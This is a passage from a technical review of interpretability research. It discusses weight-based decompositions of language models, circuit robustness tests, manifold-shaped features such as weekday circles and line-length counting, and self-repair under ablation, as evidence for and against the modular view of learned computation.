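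However, the number of parts is more stable across runs than the parts themselves. With different random seeds, the best matches between subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. Low agreement between runs would also make multiple counterparts rare, so the 2.7% is weaker evidence than it seems. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as the subcomponents are, scored only 0.44, so the training objective may explain much of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

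### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Researchers usually treat an attention head as one unit, but most query and key subcomponents in the model's second layer have weights in all six heads. Leaving out an adjustment for distance, the decomposition turns the attention score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ into a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\text{score}^{h}_{t,s} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x_t)\,(U_c^{h} \cdot U_{c'}^{h})\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_s).$$

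Here $c$ is a query subcomponent, $c'$ is a key subcomponent, and $U^h$ is the part of the write direction that belongs to head $h$. The same pair can therefore direct attention in several heads at once.

One pair of query and key subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. In several heads, the two interact most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, whereas removing most others hardly changed the average attention pattern. These heads mostly differ in what they read from the tokens they attend to, so they are probably not just copies of one another.

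The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which matters at 16% of positions. Together they direct attention to the last such boundary, nearby in some heads and further back in others. The query subcomponent therefore seems to serve two functions, depending on which key subcomponent it interacts with. An ablation supports the first function, but the evidence for the second comes only from interaction strengths and attention patterns.

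In a third, more selective example, one query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only after "it" or "there", when a matching key subcomponent is also active. This behaviour is mostly confined to two heads and is imprecise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Small circuits that fail a harder test

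To trace a whole prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues used the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction even when the rest were removed in damaging ways, and found a set of 150. The strongest route carries forward to the next position the information that "princess" is female. Another route responds to "lost" and promotes pronouns.

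For "The prince lost his crown", the set had 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the original 150 at the same positions. The 95 included the route from "lost" but not the one for femaleness. We would expect this if the model combines a reusable part for predicting a pronoun with another that supplies the gender, although the two sentences differ by only two words.

When run without the damaging removals, the search found only six subcomponents for the princess sentence. Used alone, they raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the original model's. But when an optimiser could restore any of the other subcomponents, in whole or in part, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, the set of 150 fell only to 0.443. The six evidently work well alone because the subcomponents that favour other words are missing.

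Bushnaq and colleagues think most methods for finding circuits probably have this problem, since few test for harmful combinations. This is a serious concern for circuits whose only support is that they reproduce the right answer. It matters less for results such as the swap from Texas to California, where the rest of the model stayed in place. Six subcomponents might also describe the main route correctly without being the whole explanation.

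### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing what it writes should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

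The edit worked, but a low-rank adapter (a small trained change to a weight matrix) had fewer side effects at similar strength when trained on 947 examples. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them.

Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit in a 12-layer model that normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They took two pairs of subcomponents, with one subcomponent in each pair specific to the first prompt and the other to the second, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is good evidence that the subcomponents can be separated, because nothing in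 the training had optimised them for such a swap. But the associations are short and memorised, which makes them easier to isolate than a general skill.

The same method gives some evidence against reuse. In the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for the parts that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. One subcomponent responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, although a programmer might expect a single routine to handle both. Many of the other subcomponents that process CSS are also active on other kinds of text, so removing them all would damage the model's processing of that text too.

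### How much removal a decomposition should survive

The decomposition does not fully meet its central requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. A divergence of 40 means that the removals had destroyed the model's predictions.

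Surviving every possible combination would be too strict a standard, however. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that idle circuits in superposition produce noise, and an optimiser could remove only those whose noise happens to cancel the rest. If 10,000 idle circuits each contribute either 0.005 or −0.005, their total noise is typically about 0.5, but removing all the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to about 25.

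To limit this, the team's evaluation applies the same removals to every text in a batch, which makes the search more likely to find general faults than noise in one text. The breakdown after 320 steps is therefore probably not due to one unlucky input. As a practical standard, the team suggests that a decomposition should survive the removals researchers are likely to make. They do not know how much robustness is enough for explanations to combine across a whole model.

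The failures under a long search might mean that training has not found the right parts, or that no clean division exists. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and say that it could not otherwise be divided into separate functional units. Training rewards sets of subcomponents that fit this assumption, so finding that each position needs only 205 of them is weak evidence that the model is modular. Applying the method to a network with random weights would help show how much of the apparent structure comes from the method.

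### Larger models and looser requirements

Shi and colleagues note that these demonstrations used models at least ten times smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which public dictionaries exist. Two later methods work on larger models, but they no longer require every combination of removals to be harmless.

The first method, from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), pairs each subcomponent with a latent from a sparse dictionary, so that the subcomponent is active only when its latent is. It also trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the model's final output. Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

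| Model | Activation-grounded method | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Removing the adversarial method's subcomponents from the weights also affected a chosen feature no more selectively than removing random ones. In Qwen3-8B, the new method's edits were 6.7 times as selective as random edits. These results suggest that the adversarial method does not yet scale well, but its developers designed it to split whole models and say it needs careful tuning. The new method's subcomponents depend on a dictionary, so they may be as unstable as the dictionary's latents.

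Cao and colleagues also split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into subcomponents and recovered parts of the circuit for choosing a name. In one inhibition head, deleting one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the weights largely removed the head's attention to the repeated name.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each subcomponent reads from and writes to only a few channels. The method needed less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed for similar accuracy. The team also applied it to a matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. The method's circuits had fewer connections at the same performance, though forcing most connections to zero gives it an obvious advantage on that measure.

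Yan and colleagues also measured how their subcomponents affect one another. In the second matrix of an MLP block, most subcomponents' contributions were nearly uncorrelated. In the first matrix, whose output goes through the neurons' nonlinearity, the effect of one subcomponent often depended on others. The team therefore warns against treating every subcomponent as independent.

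## Evidence for continuous and redundant computation

Latents, neurons and rank-one subcomponents all divide a network into small, separate pieces, but the computation may not be divided the same way. A network can store a continuous quantity, such as a date or a length, as a position on a curve, which no single direction captures. Networks also often keep an ability after researchers remove the parts that seemed to produce it. Critics of the modular view rely heavily on these two observations.

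### Weekdays on a circle

A single direction suits a property that a text has to a greater or lesser degree, but not the days of the week, which form a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around one circle and the months around another.

A circle needs two dimensions, so the team had to rule out that it was just two separate one-dimensional features. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if, for some choice of axes, its coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or are never active together, as with one axis for each of two dog breeds. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle meet neither condition. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other, and however we shift and turn the axes,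 each coordinate is zero on at most two days, so both are active on at least three.

A sparse autoencoder has no latent for a circle. It can only add positive amounts of fixed directions, so it covers the circle with latents that each handle an arc. Suppose that neighbouring latents are $s$ degrees apart. To reconstruct a point midway between two of them, at distance 1 from the centre, the dictionary needs both, with a total strength of

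$$\frac{1}{\cos(s/2)}.$$

That comes to 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The sparsity penalty grows with this total, so a larger dictionary lowers the penalty slightly by dividing the circle more finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows trained SAEs of these three sizes dividing a circle in this way, and even with 24 latents, no single latent represents the whole circle.

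Intervening on one of these latents can have odd effects. Suppose that a dictionary has one latent for each day, evenly spaced around a circle, and that the model's state is "Wednesday" at strength 1. Adding "Friday" at strength 1 gives a vector that points to Thursday and is 25% too long. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this kind of mismatch explains why steering with single latents often works poorly. They found curves for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, and moving the state along such a curve changed the output smoothly.

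Bhalla and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes. When about four latents were active per input, a compact group of latents covered each shape. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents responded to every point. SAEs for language models tend towards this redundancy. The team proposes treating whole geometric objects, instead of single directions, as the basic units, but admits it is partly hoping that these shapes are "manifolds" in the mathematical sense of smooth surfaces.

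A model can store days on a circle without using the circle to calculate. Engels and colleagues concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in calendar arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues later looked for the circles in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds in base ten. They could recover the circle at the token for the starting day or month in every part of the model. The addition takes place at the last token in layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. The circle therefore seems to hold the input and the final answer, but not the sum. Changing the starting day would change the answer whether or not the model adds by moving around the circle, so such an intervention cannot establish that it does.

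### Measuring a line of text

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* provides the best evidence that a language model computes with a whole curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. In one prompt, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42, so "tin" would fit but the model should start a new line for "aluminum". Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to count characters, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

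Ten latents respond to the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts, two are active at once. The average residual streams for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variation. Moving the state to another point on the curve within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the dimensions that hold the curve seriously hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

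An attention head compares this count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. In a simplified version, a count of $i$ sits at the angle $\varphi i$ on an arc, and a width of $w$ at $\varphi w$. A head that turns every count by $\varphi\varepsilon$ then gives the attention score

$$\cos\bigl(\varphi\,(w - i - \varepsilon)\bigr),$$

which peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. One rotation does the work for every line. The real curves are more complicated, but the measurements fit this account. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's weights have acted on them, it is close to 1 for widths slightly greater than the count.

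One such head is not precise enough, because its output is similar with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses several heads, each with its own offset, and their sum separates all the cases. It then represents the space left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary the team derived from averages ranked a position with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

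We could describe the same computation with latents, but the single rotation would become a table with an entry for every pairing of a count latent and a width latent. The team calls this a "complexity tax", though they regard both descriptions as true. They needed the latents to find the curve. When they began with probes and patching alone, they looked for the wrong quantities in the wrong places and made little progress.

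The curve can reasonably be considered a module itself, though one larger than a single direction. The character count keeps its meaning across line widths, researchers can change it without rebuilding anything else, and it matters mainly for line breaks. Comparison by rotation also occurs in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where Dunefsky and colleagues found countdown heads that use the same geometry for sentences and DNA sequences. By these standards, the curve is a better candidate for a unit than most latents.

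The mechanism that produces the count is harder to call a module, because no single head counts characters. Five heads in the first layer each write along nearly a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. These five account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across two layers account for 97%.

The count is a stable variable, but some of the heads that compute it behave differently in other texts. In listings of changes to computer code, the symbol "@@" can mark a new place to start counting, and heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to the symbol instead. When the team inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model got worse at predicting the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested had a modest effect, and the most disruptive were mainly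 code symbols and separators.

### When other parts make up for a missing one

The first well-known case of self-repair came from the name task. When researchers removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, other heads partly took over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured exactly where the compensation comes from. They tracked the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. If the removed heads used to add $D$ to this margin directly, the margin falls by

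$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

$R$ comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream. When the team removed the ten most important heads from GPT-2 XL, these terms together restored 0.97 points of the margin, including 0.32 from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

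Compensation can completely hide a part's contribution. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, when attention heads that contributed 0.5 points to the margin were removed, the rest of the model compensated with about 0.55 points, so the margin ended up slightly higher. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads were useless or even harmful.

The problem also affects tests of specificity. Suppose a part contributes equally to two tasks, but only one of them has a backup. Removing the part will then harm the other task much more, only because that task has no backup.

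The same removal in a Pythia model with 12 billion weights left about 0.38 of the 0.5 points unrepaired, mainly because the larger model has less suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtract only 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model. Ablation is therefore more accurate for the larger model on this task, though that may not hold for other abilities or model families. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by looking up what followed the current token last time. Removing the five strongest induction heads in each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large.

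Most of the ability depends on a much larger group of heads, which in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024. Removing all of them destroyed 97.1% of the ability, while removing the same number of other heads destroyed only 2.9%. But a group with 43% of the heads almost certainly serves many other purposes too. The group is also not sharply defined, since removing another set of heads that included only half of it destroyed 90.5% of the ability.

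### Repair or a standing counterweight

"Repair" suggests that parts change what they do once another part is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they usually don't. Their main experiments use four language models that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much 81 other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. They fitted each contribution with a straight line,

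$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the main neurons have their normal values, at $\lambda = 0$ they no longer distinguish true from false, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have the values for the opposite statement. Of the 81 contributions, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 contributions counteract the main neurons' signal during normal operation, and counteract it less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between, with no sign of a part that switches on only after damage.

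Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the margin for the right answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, leaving a margin of 3. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, so the margin falls to 0. This drop of 3 correctly measures the neuron's net effect, but the neuron's own contribution was 4. If the two are confused, the difference of 1 looks like repair.

If this account is right, self-repair does not count against modularity, because a counterweight that follows the same rule before and after an ablation has not changed its function. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. But the main experiments cover only one task, and the team chose the 81 candidates because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Gupta and colleagues' term $B$ could also consist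 of counterweights, or it could include genuine backups.

The same analysis shows a further problem with ablation. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the distinction, but setting it to zero goes far beyond that. On a true statement, zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, four times a full reversal. On a false one, it corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, an exaggerated version of the normal signal. The same ablation therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of statement, neither of which the researcher chose.

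### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A network might also perform an operation through many weak parts, none of which performs it alone. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama-3 does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each active only for a limited range of numbers. In an invented example, one rule might favour even answers, another might favour answers that end in 4 or 9, and a third might favour answers from 10 to 19. Only 14 fits all three rules, so together they can select it even though none of them can add.

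Feucht and colleagues found a base-ten adder in Llama-3.1-8B that consists of 28 neurons. Any one of them, studied alone, would look like one of these heuristic rules. For instance, one responds to even sums. But as a group they come close to being a subroutine for addition, because they write their results in a common code that later layers can read for any of the sums tested. The two accounts may therefore describe some of the same neurons at different scales.

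The compact adder does not replace the heuristics entirely, because the model still gets some sums right without it. The step after the adder looks more like a heuristic. To turn 14 into February, the model has to subtract 12, yet Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B cannot do explicit sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. If it had a general routine for remainders, we would expect it to use it for those sums too. It may instead have learned separately which sums go with which months.

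### Coalitions without a conductor

Queloz and Beckmann build a general account of language models from findings like these. They compare a model to a jury made up of successive panels, which stand for the layers. Each panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which stands for the residual stream, and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others rely on crude impressions. Nobody presides, but the jury must return one verdict at the end. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony, and they claim that several different coalitions within a model can each be enough for a task, so none is indispensable.

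Queloz and Beckmann distinguish two forms of polyphony. In compositional polyphony, no single contribution is enough, as with the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. They warn that finding a crude heuristic therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a sound method, because the heuristic may be one part of it. In realisational polyphony, a model has several circuits that could each do the whole task. Here they warn that finding a known circuit idle doesn't show that the model lacks a sound method, because the model may be using another sound circuit.

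Compositional polyphony is no objection to subroutines, since the parts of an ordinary program cannot do its whole job alone either. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on matching parentheses in which a model's unreliable mechanisms outweighed its reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. This suggests that the mechanisms are distinct, because nobody could strengthen some of them selectively if they were all thoroughly mixed.

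They also describe a small transformer that learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan but sometimes predicted impossible turns. Beckmann and colleagues recovered an accurate street map from its activations. The errors came from a separate step, locating the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on long or disrupted trips. As in the GPT-2 medium colour-naming example, a working part received a bad input.

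Realisational polyphony is a more serious challenge, and the case for it rests heavily on the pairs of nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. Queloz and Beckmann emphasise that the model can do without any one of three core connections. Chen and colleagues' figures support this, but they also show that the model can't compensate for losing two. With only the three connections, the model's accuracy at choosing the right name is 86.7%. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

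The number of circuits researchers find also depends on what they require a circuit to do. When another search method required a circuit only to pick the right name, the circuits from repeated runs had 35 of 644 connections in common. When Chen and colleagues required a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible word, the circuits had 226 of 787 in common. Many small networks can choose between two names, but far fewer can also reproduce GPT-2's probabilities. When the team excluded the three core connections, they found no circuit that did the whole task well, but they found good ones for each of the two possible orders of the names. Some of the alternative circuits may therefore be specialised for different sentences.

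Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that their evidence comes from relatively small models, and treat it as proof of what transformers can do. Larger models may not be equally redundant, given the repair figures for Pythia.

### Which findings contradict the subroutine claim

When a feature lies on a curve, the unit of computation spans several dimensions instead of a single direction. In the adder, the unit is a group of neurons instead of one. Counterweights, which offset a unit's effect, make its contribution harder to measure. These findings don't contradict the claim that learned features are modular units of computation. Contradicting it would take evidence that a part's function changes with its surroundings, or that a model keeps separate copies of a function when one would be enough.

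The clearest evidence that a component's function can change comes from the heads that count characters, which start counting from a different place when they meet "@@". Even this can be interpreted as modular, with the heads performing the same count from the wrong starting point. Duplicated computation is a more direct failure of reuse. Some of the spare routes in GPT-2 are probably duplicates, although nobody has shown that they perform the same steps.

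Queloz and Beckmann describe a case in which GPT-4o failed to reuse its knowledge of rhyme when writing a poem. It could explain that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. But when it was given a first line ending in "out" and asked to complete the poem, it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered, when asked, that the two words do not rhyme. A program with one routine for checking rhymes would have called it while writing. Behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether GPT-4o has no such routine for writing, or has one that other mechanisms overrode.
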